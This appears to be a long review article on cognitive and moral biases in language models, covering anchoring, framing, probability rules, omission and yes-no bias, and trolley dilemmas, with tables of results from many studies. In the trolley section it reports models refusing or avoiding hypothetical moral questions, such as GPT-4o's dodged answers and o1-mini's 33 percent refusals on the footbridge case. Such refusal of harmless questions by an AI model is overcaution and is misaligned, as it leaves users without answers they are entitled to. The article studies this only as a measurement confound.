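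When Kraishan added a one-line instruction telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, their average anchoring score fell by 0.015, or about a tenth. The score fell on all five anchoring tests but not in every model, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Reasoning helped much more on the bat-and-ball puzzles, which a few steps of arithmetic can solve. A budget for promoting a new service has no correct value, so a model cannot check its answer. The model is also given only one of the two prompts. To remove the bias, it would have to identify the number in its prompt as irrelevant and work out how far that number had moved its answer.

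These results come from one battery and a limited range of models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models rarely reasoned for more than a few thousand tokens. The preprint has a single author, and no people took the tests alongside the models.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement about framing arises because researchers use the term for different experiments. Malberg and colleagues tested how models rate something described by its successes or its failures. The disease problem offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote in a game where anyone who chooses option A survives, but those who choose option B die if too few others choose it.

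The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials when the prompt began with the survival of the person choosing, and in 68.8 percent when it emphasised that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The size of the change varied between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from 25 to 35 percent.

This is a large effect of wording, but it isn't obvious which direction would count as human, and Wang and Zhang did not compare the models with people. The wording may also be relevant to the choice, because each voter would expect the others to read the same prompt. A prompt that emphasises joint survival could make the others more likely to choose B, which would give someone who wants to help the group a better reason to choose B too.

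The response format can also change the size of a framing effect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to calculate the chance of success from either success rates or the equivalent failure rates. Some prompts asked for several estimates, and others also asked for a weight for each. Asking for weights widened the gap between answers to the two wordings by 3.88 percentage points.

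Jhang's study is also one of the few to test models released in the second half of 2026. It includes GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang collected the data from October into November 2026, after publishing the hypotheses for the main experiments.

Studies disagree about which way status-quo bias runs in language models. Malberg and colleagues found a preference for change, whereas Horton and colleagues had earlier found a preference for the current state. Jhang pointed out that such prompts often combine several things. For example, an option described as the current arrangement may seem to have been chosen for a good reason, and so to be worth keeping. Jhang told the models that the label was random and that switching cost nothing, then asked how likely each option was to be better for the person in the story. None of the planned tests found a reliable effect of the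 label or of a preselected option, but advice from an adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had a large effect. This suggests that the models in earlier studies may have been responding to implied advice, although judging someone else's options could differ from making a choice.

Findings conflict on whether more capable models resist anchoring. Jhang cites work by Huang and colleagues and by Takenami and colleagues in which reasoning models were less susceptible. Jhang also cites Lou and Sun (2026), who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the models were told to ignore the anchor number.

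An important difference between these studies may be whether the model knows the answer. Jhang used factual quantities, with anchors 1.5 times above and below the true value, and measured anchoring as

ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

If the true value is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 620 after the high anchor and 580 after the low one scores 0.08, and a model that repeats the anchors scores 1. When Jhang described the anchors as the output of a random number generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average scores. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored about 0.95. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped their planned anchoring tests. A model doesn't need an anchor when it knows the answer, but this doesn't show that it would ignore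 one when setting a budget.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened, also changed direction between studies. It averaged +0.33 in the battery by Malberg and colleagues. Jhang told models what had happened, then asked them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability than when they had not been told. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher, so the model might have been overcorrecting for what it knew. Jhang did not identify a cause, however, and the reversal was not among the effects the study set out to confirm.

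The same test battery may also give different results in different languages. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared 1,521 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 507 from people. The effects varied between English, Hebrew and Russian, and between the models.

### Rules of probability

Disputes about the right answer are less of a problem for tests of the rules of probability. People break one of these rules, the conjunction rule, in the Linda problem. Two others are that "A or B" cannot be less probable than A (the disjunction rule) and that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1 (the complementarity rule).

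Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with a large dataset of human judgments on all three rules. They concluded that GPT-5 was more coherent than the human participants, who had no special training. In a discussion of conjunction tasks, Jhang cites the study's violation rates as 18.8 percent for GPT-5 and 58.5 percent for people, but does not specify which rules these rates cover.

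Earlier models seem to have been more like people in this respect. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths found that models often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the conjunction rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5 percent of cases and Mistral Large in 10 percent.

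*OptimismBench* also tested whether the same models' probability estimates kept moving in the right direction as a relevant quantity increased. They did much worse on this test than on the conjunction rule. Each of the five models reversed direction in 28 to 33 percent of the English tests, and Gemini Flash 3 did so in 47 percent of the Japanese tests. A model that follows the conjunction rule can therefore still make incoherent judgments.

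Jhang also tested base-rate neglect, the error people made when they ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers. Suppose 1 percent of people have a condition, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but gives a false alarm for 10 percent of everyone else. A person who tests positive has only an 8.33 percent chance of having the condition, because false alarms greatly outnumber real cases. The newest models' direct answers were almost exactly right.

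Success on a familiar problem can still depend on its wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests of Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each available answer. On a task with the same structure as the Linda problem, Jev was right in all 500 trials with the original version and wrong in all 500 with an edited version. Reversing the order of the answers never changed its choice. The text-regularity explanation predicts this pattern, but one edited problem does not show how often it occurs.

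Jev also gave inconsistent probabilities on another set of questions, where exactly one of three labels applied to each item (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026). The three probabilities should have added up to 1, but when Jev judged each label separately, their sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. People tend to make the same error when they judge the parts of a whole separately. Any system that answers each question without access to the others could make it too, so it is weak evidence of human influence.

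### What the uneven pattern implies

In the battery by Malberg and colleagues, 24 of 30 biases ran in the human direction on average. Nearly all would if models were biased as people in general are, and about half would if the directions were random. If the biases were independent and each were equally likely to run either way, 24 or more would run in the human direction about once in 1,400 times. The biases are not independent, since the same models took every test, but the result is still difficult to attribute to chance.

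Some of those positive scores could have causes other than inherited habits of judgment. A question about spending more than 87 percent of a budget can imply that such a figure is reasonable, and a system trained to be helpful might act on that suggestion even if it had never learned anchoring from people. Jhang's random labels and random numbers remove such suggestions, and the effects were mostly small in the strongest models.

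The biases that have weakened in newer models are mainly errors that calculation can correct, such as base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. This pattern fits the shared-constraint explanation. The evidence is less consistent for questions of judgment, which calculation cannot settle.

The reversed biases are evidence against simple copying, but they do not rule out human influence, because people write about how they ought to decide as well as how they do. Investors tend to hold on to falling assets, but books on investing often tell them to cut their losses. A model trained on those books could learn the advice and sell the falling asset every time. It would then have learned something that writers endorse, which is arguably closer to a value than an unwanted bias is.

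Human text could then explain a bias in either direction, so to test the idea, researchers would have to predict the direction in advance. They could, for example, measure whether the training text more often recommends selling a falling asset or describes people keeping one.

People do not show every bias equally strongly in every story, so an uneven pattern also needs a human comparison. *Humans and LLMs diverge on probabilistic inferences* (2026) provides one for judgments of likelihood. Between 25 and 30 people judged how likely each of 210 conclusions was, and their answers varied considerably. Eight reasoning models consistently failed to reproduce that spread. A model may therefore match the human average without matching the range of human judgments.

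## Omission bias and the habit of answering "no" in moral dilemmas

Few of the large test batteries included human participants. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same moral dilemmas to models and people. They focused on omission bias and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of whether it meant acting or not acting.

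### Twenty-two dilemmas with a human comparison

For their first study, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. The researchers asked four models either to answer as a research participant would or to give advice on the decision. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so the newest dates from 2024.

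Thirteen of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good. They included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine were collective action problems, in which everyone is worse off if each person does what is best for themselves. One was about saving water during a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they did so more than the human participants. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, which suggests they weren't simply following rules that forbid acts such as killing, which a person can't break by doing nothing. The preference doesn't extend to every kind of decision, since most models leaned away from the status quo in the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues.

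In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, mainly when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it didn't.

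These figures fit a model with two leanings of similar strength, one towards altruism and one towards inaction. The leanings cancel out when altruism requires action and reinforce each other when it doesn't. "Amplified" is a fair description of the models' bias in the moral dilemmas, but it doesn't seem to fit these problems, where the people showed no preference for inaction.

### Telling inaction from the word "no"

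An example from 404 Media shows how rewording a question can separate omission bias from a habit of answering "no". Someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether they leave the call to help, or whether they stay on the call rather than help. A person who answers "no" to both versions contradicts themselves.

These two questions can't show whether someone who stays on the call prefers inaction or just cares more about the meeting. That takes a second situation, in which the meeting hasn't started and the roommate is sitting beside them, so that helping requires no change of course. With both wordings of both situations, each kind of respondent produces a different pattern:

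| Question | Always avoids action | Always answers "no" | Always helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave it to help? | No | No | Yes |
| On the call: do you stay on it rather than help? | Yes | No | No |
| With the roommate: do you leave her for the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate: do you stay and help her? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers that mean inaction | 100% | 50% | 50% |
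| Answers of "no" | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The two questions about leaving are not enough to distinguish a respondent who always avoids action from one who always answers "no".

In their preregistered second study, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 new participants. The models still favoured inaction, so the original wording alone did not explain the omission bias. Most models also favoured "no" and could reverse their decision or advice when the wording changed. People's answers were much more stable. In an earlier preprint, Cheung and colleagues found a tendency to answer "no" in every model except GPT-4o.

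The third study, also preregistered, used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The 491 participants and four models judged stories about matters such as helping a roommate or choosing between a partner and friends. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

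According to 404 Media, the questions asked either whether someone was in the wrong for doing something or whether they were in the wrong for not doing it. A lenient judge could consistently answer "no" to both, because both choices may be acceptable, so leniency could explain some of the models' gap. But people showed a much smaller gap on the same stories, and leniency can't explain a "no" to both questions about the roommate, where the respondent has to do one thing or the other.

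Dolan adds that the human participants did not show the models' strong omission bias in these everyday stories. This makes it harder to argue that the models learned the bias by copying how people resolve such conflicts. The models might have exaggerated a small human tendency. If 60 percent of people would choose inaction in a dilemma, a model that always gives the most common answer will choose it every time. That could explain the stronger bias in the 13 moral dilemmas, but it is less convincing where people had no clear preference for inaction. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot tuning and concluded that the tuning was the likely source of both biases.

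### What pulls a model towards "no"

A yes–no bias could reflect a moral tendency, such as a general reluctance to approve of things, or it could have nothing to do with morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers to moral questions. They argued that earlier conclusions about language models' moral judgments did not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the results.

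*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tried to identify what the bias consists of. When a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of something, it rejects the proposal, produces the word "no" and picks the option in a particular position. The bias could be toward any of these three. Reversing the question changes what "no" means but doesn't show which of the three is responsible.

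Huang therefore varied each factor separately and kept the combinations balanced. The prompts told the same story and asked about the same course of action, changing only whether the question began "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE". Some listed "yes" first and others "no" first. In another set of prompts, the letters A and B stood for "yes" and "no", and Huang also swapped which letter meant which. The stories were 20 moral dilemmas, 19 of which used the same text as Cheung and colleagues. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered them in 23 configurations, most of which differed in how much reasoning they allowed. The experiment used 1.35 million separate conversations.

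For each dilemma, one option serves the greater good at the cost of breaking a moral rule or harming someone. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses this option when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. Then

pull = p₊ − p₋ and stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1.

A model that answers consistently has p₊ = p₋ and a pull of zero. A model that always answers "no" has a pull of −1. If a model endorses the option 30 percent of the time when this requires a "yes" and 80 percent of the time when it requires a "no", its pull is −0.5, a strong leaning towards "no". Its stance is +0.1, so it slightly favours the option once the effect of the answer word is removed.

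The order of the answers divides the pull into two parts. If d₁ is the pull with "yes" printed first and d₂ the pull with "no" printed first, then

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2 and position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2.

The two effects add up to d₁, the pull that a researcher would measure by always listing "yes" first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, close to the minimum, and most of it came from the word:

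| Model | Pull with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Pull towards affirming, with letters A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

When the answer options were letters instead of words, the two Claude models had no reliable tendency to accept or reject what the question proposed. Their bias came from the word "no" and its position on the page, rather than from a reluctance to approve. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain because Huang could not use some of the two models' answers.

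GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, looked almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", but when letters stood for the answers, it tended to choose whichever letter meant "yes", whether the question was about approving or opposing. It did the same with other pairs of labels. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar tendency, at +0.26 without reasoning. These newer models therefore tended to affirm, whereas most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested tended to answer "no".

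This tendency to affirm may depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". Huang repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Luna with fully rewritten questions like those of Cheung and colleagues, each asking about one of the two courses of action. The effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The result with "approve" and "oppose" is therefore weak evidence about how the model would answer the original dilemmas.

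The verbs raise another difficulty, because someone who is undecided neither approves nor opposes and can answer "no" to both without contradiction. Huang acknowledges that forced answers cannot fully exclude this, but gives reasons to doubt that it explains the bias. When the models could reply in their own words, they committed to one option in 97.5 percent of cases. The bias towards "no" also collapsed when other labels replaced the word, a change that would not have made an undecided model any less undecided. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet it had almost no bias towards either "yes" or "no".

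Even so, indecision affects how much the bias matters. Huang had models rate how acceptable each option was on numerical scales, with no "yes" or "no" involved. The difference between the two ratings, θ, ranges from −1 to +1 and gives a separate measure of the model's stance. Huang then modelled the yes–no answers as

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bias is m, and s describes how gradually the model moves from rejecting an option to endorsing it.

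With m = −0.3 and s = 0.3, a model that is evenly divided (θ = 0) endorses the option 27 percent of the time when that requires a "yes" and 73 percent when it requires a "no". A model that strongly favours the option (θ = 1) endorses it 91 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. The same bias therefore changes many answers in close cases but few in clear ones. A model can appear unbiased because few of the dilemmas are difficult for it, which is Huang's explanation for the small overall pull in Gemini 3 Flash.

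Reasoning weakened the bias towards "no" in some models, by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most extensive reasoning almost eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained. The models' written decisions correlated strongly with their numerical ratings (median 0.87), so the models had fairly stable stances that the yes–no format had partly hidden.

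The omission bias is largely separate from the yes–no bias. Huang classified answers by whether they served the greater good or followed a rule, and inaction can do either. A model that consistently preferred inaction would have no yes–no bias, since it would switch between "yes" and "no" depending on how the question was worded. Its preference would appear in the option it endorsed.

The ratings give one indirect hint that these models may not strongly prefer inaction. Six of the stories have an action version and an omission version, which differ in whether the person must act to serve the greater good. If models strongly preferred inaction, they should favour the greater good much more in the omission versions. But when Huang ranked 18 dilemmas by the models' average stance, the two versions of each of the stories about medicine, a ransom and assisted suicide were next to each other. A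 ranking is a crude measure, and judging how acceptable something is differs from choosing it. Still, this gives some reason to check whether newer models have the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in models from 2024.

### The injured deer and the OMIT benchmark

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test that covers some of those newer models. It has 218 moral scenarios, each with two versions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes.

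In one scenario, a driver hits a deer, which lies in the road badly injured and suffering. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend euthanise the deer. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. There are four possible pairs of answers:

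| Have the friend euthanise it? | Stop the friend? | Result for the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A quick death in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Continued suffering in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffering in the first, death in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Death in the first, suffering in the second | Action bias |

A model can therefore choose inaction in one version without counting as biased, as long as it chooses the same outcome in the other. People who see a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it might defend answering "no" to both, and Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that acting is morally better.

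The table gives the share of each kind of answer for ten of the 13 models tested. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
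| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |

The number in the names of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models is their size in billions of parameters. In all three families, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often. Lee and colleagues caution against treating this as a general law, since the models in a family may also differ in their training. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely answered "no" to both questions, but it answered "yes" to both more often than any other model, so its low omission rate doesn't mean it was consistent.

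These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas because of how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. They began with 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, an earlier collection, and had GPT-5 rewrite each in two versions. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each version five times, in the role of a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. A scenario entered the benchmark only if at least one of these philosophers consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

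The eight models in the main experiment answered "no" to both questions in 30 percent of the chosen scenarios, 12 percent of those left out, and 17 percent of a random sample from the whole pool. The five other models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in an average of 16.6 percent of the benchmark scenarios and 7.5 percent of a random sample. Lee and colleagues present the difference as evidence that their method finds scenarios that expose the bias. Huang's results suggest why it would. Scenarios that divide the philosophers are probably close calls for the models too, and a slight leaning affects close calls most.

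### The missing control

The apparent omission bias may instead be a habit of answering "no". The questions in OMIT ask whether to start something or whether to stop it, so "no" means inaction in both versions. They correspond to the two questions about leaving in the roommate example. A model that always answered "no" would have an omission bias of 100 percent, and one that always answered "yes" would have an action bias of 100 percent. None of the conditions that Lee and colleagues report reverses the meaning of the words. They could have added questions in which "yes" meant inaction, such as whether the driver will leave the deer as it is or let the friend go ahead.

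Without that control, the results for individual models offer only indirect clues, and these conflict. GPT-4o, the only model without a tendency to answer "no" in the earlier preprint by Cheung and colleagues, had the lowest omission rate of the 13 models, as one would expect if OMIT mostly measured a preference for the word "no". But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the strongest preference for "no" in Huang's experiment, answered "no" twice in only 17.9 percent of OMIT's scenarios. That rate would be surprisingly low if the word alone were responsible, unless the preference depends heavily on the verbs or most of the scenarios were clear cases for this model.

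OMIT also has no human participants, so Lee and colleagues can show that Gemma-3-12B is less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B, but not that either is more biased than people. The experiments by Cheung and colleagues are still better evidence for that comparison, although they used older models.

### Changing the answers with a prompt

Lee and colleagues also tested whether different instructions could make the eight main models more consistent. Asking them to think step by step lowered the average omission rate from 30 to 14 percent, and asking them to state a general moral principle and then apply it lowered the rate to 20.7 percent. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. Llama-3.1-70B at first answered "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report that was about to be submitted. After reasoning step by step about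 the patients' needs, it still declined to report the colleague but chose to withdraw the report, which protected the supply of medicine in both versions.

Two other instructions, which both asked for a tentative answer first, made the models less consistent. The omission rate rose to 40.4 percent when the models then had to argue for the opposite and answer again, and to 56.7 percent when they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed and then return to the original question. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers early tends to choose inaction and then rationalise the choice. The successful instructions put the reasoning before any answer.

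The improvement was partly a shift from a bias toward "no" to a bias toward "yes". Thinking step by step raised the share of scenarios in which the models answered "yes" to both questions from 6.2 to 14.3 percent. Of the 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same, and 73 changed to "yes" twice. The instruction to state a principle had opposite effects on two models, reducing the omission rate of Llama-3.1-70B from 11 to 1.4 percent and raising that of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.1 to 89.6 percent.

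Step-by-step reasoning reduced bias in moral dilemmas, whereas Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it in management decisions. One difference is that a moral dilemma states what will happen under each choice, so a model can choose an outcome and then work out which answer leads to it. This fits the shared-constraint explanation but doesn't show which bias shrank, because the same procedure would help a model biased towards the word "no" as much as one biased against acting.

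## Trolley problems and other moral judgments under changes of wording

People draw moral distinctions between actions as well as between acting and not acting. The best-known examples are two stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless it is diverted or stopped. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Both actions save five people and kill one, but people accept pulling the lever much more readily.

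*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across the countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley and 51 percent would push the man. In a third story, the lever diverts the trolley onto a track where one person's body stops it before it reaches the five, and 72 percent would pull the lever. In every country, support was highest for diverting the trolley in the first story, lower in the third, and lowest for pushing the man. The percentages are less dependable than this order, because about a third of the visitors were young, college-educated men, and in some other samples most people refuse to push.

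Psychologists point to two differences between the lever and bridge cases. In the bridge case, the man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas in the lever case the death is a side effect. Pushing the man also requires physical force against him. In the third story, the death is a means but involves no such force, which may be why the story falls in between.

The pair is a useful test for language models because "yes" means acting in both stories. A model with only a bias toward inaction, or toward the word "no", would give the same answer to both.

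### An apparent turn towards utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, so they favour both pulling the lever and pushing the person. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as using a person as a means, can be wrong even when they have the best results. Researchers therefore often call "yes" the utilitarian answer, although people can give it for other reasons.

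The psychologist Joshua Greene has linked utilitarian judgments in people to deliberation. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) tested whether models that reason more are also more utilitarian. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024. Their lever prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. They used a similar prompt for the footbridge case and ran each prompt 1,000 times on each model.

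| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues considered this clear evidence of a shift in ethical stance. They also acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts, and that the refusals probably came from restrictions on violent content.

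Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o3. Each model then answered four versions of each prompt 100 times. One version asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", another told the story in full instead of just naming it, and a third asked whether the action was morally permissible instead of "Should I". The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

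| Model | Dilemma | Original | "No or Yes" | Full story | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Trolley | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trolley | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Footbridge | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | Trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | Footbridge | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | Trolley | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
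| o3 | Footbridge | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

Rewording the trolley problem eliminated the apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4o had said "yes" to the original prompt only 14 percent of the time, but it had rarely said "no" either. It refused to answer in 21 percent of cases and gave no clear answer in 48 percent. Its low rate of "yes" answers was therefore mostly due to avoiding the question, not to objecting to pulling the lever.

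Himmelreich attributes this avoidance to safety training, triggered by a request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with the full story apparently kept the words "Should I" and GPT-4o still said "yes" every time. The trigger may have been the combination of a request for advice and a famous name. GPT-4o also gave a clear "no" in about 17 percent of its answers to the original prompt and 30.7 percent in the earlier experiment. Those answers could be moral judgments or another form of caution.

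A smaller open model also avoided the question under some wordings. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes 31 of Llama's responses to trolley prompts. In one, Llama wrote that the decision depended on one's moral perspective. When another prompt presented the choice as a medical emergency protocol, Llama called rerouting the trolley the right thing to do. An AI system helped classify the responses, and no person has independently repeated the classification.

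The wording also affects what a "yes" means. Someone can think that pulling the lever is permissible without thinking that anyone should pull it, so a model that calls it permissible is not necessarily utilitarian. GPT-4o-mini said "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its 100 percent "yes" rate is poor evidence of a moral view.

GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30 percent on 5 March to 14 percent on 14 March, although neither the prompt nor the model's version had changed. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered its safety filters or some other part of the system that runs the model.

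### The difference that remains

Although the percentages varied widely, every model said "yes" more often to the trolley problem than to the footbridge dilemma under all four wordings. The difference was clearest in GPT-4o, which always chose to pull the lever and never to push the man when given the full stories. Refusals cannot explain this, because GPT-4o answered "no" to at least 97 percent of the footbridge prompts. Nor can a preference for inaction or for one answer word.

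GPT-4o distinguished between the two cases as people do, though more sharply. This is better evidence of human influence than a high share of "yes" answers would be, because a system that only counted deaths would treat the cases alike, and one that refused to cause any death would reject both. The reasoning models accepted pushing more often when given the full story, so Pfeffer and colleagues may have been partly right about the footbridge. But o3 agreed that pushing was permissible in only 9 percent of cases, which doesn't suggest a settled utilitarian view.

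The models could still have memorised the distinction, because philosophers have discussed both stories since the 1970s, and either story is still familiar when described in full. Less familiar dilemmas provide a stronger test.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 dilemmas that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Both models refused to push the man, as did 50 to 65 percent of the people, depending on the language they used. When the choice was to push the man, flip a switch or do nothing, both models chose to flip the switch, while people split fairly evenly among the three options.

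In six of the other dilemmas, ChatGPT and Claude rated a more direct and a less direct way of causing harm for a good end, each on a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In one, a hospital could save five patients by taking the organs of a comatose patient, which ChatGPT rated 1 and Claude rated 2. The hospital could instead move the five into intensive care and leave an elderly woman to die without it, which the models rated 4 and 5. In every dilemma except one about a car crash, both models rated the less direct harm at least as moral as the more direct one.

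This suggests the distinction extends beyond the trolley stories, but the evidence is thin. Barabadi and colleagues queried the models through their ordinary web pages and reported one answer per question, and the options differed in more than how direct the harm was. Newer versions sometimes chose differently from older ones. ChatGPT 5 matched ChatGPT 4 in 82.4 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 70.6 percent.

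The models were also not consistently closer to one moral theory. Both approved of taking the hospital director's son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as did 55.5 percent of people. Both answered "no" to keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé and having lunch with a judge to win a case. That was the rule-following answer to all three questions, so a tendency to answer "no" could have contributed to the result.

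### Moral principles without a story

Researchers can also avoid the famous stories by asking about general principles. Unlike the trolley problem, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire by Kahane and colleagues, separates two parts of utilitarianism. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should promote everyone's good equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. One item, for example, is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective charities could use it. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for the greater good.

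Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale's nine statements to 15 models. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, so that a preference for high numbers or for agreement would tend to cancel out. Each model answered every version ten times. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, for laypeople and six of the models.

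| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

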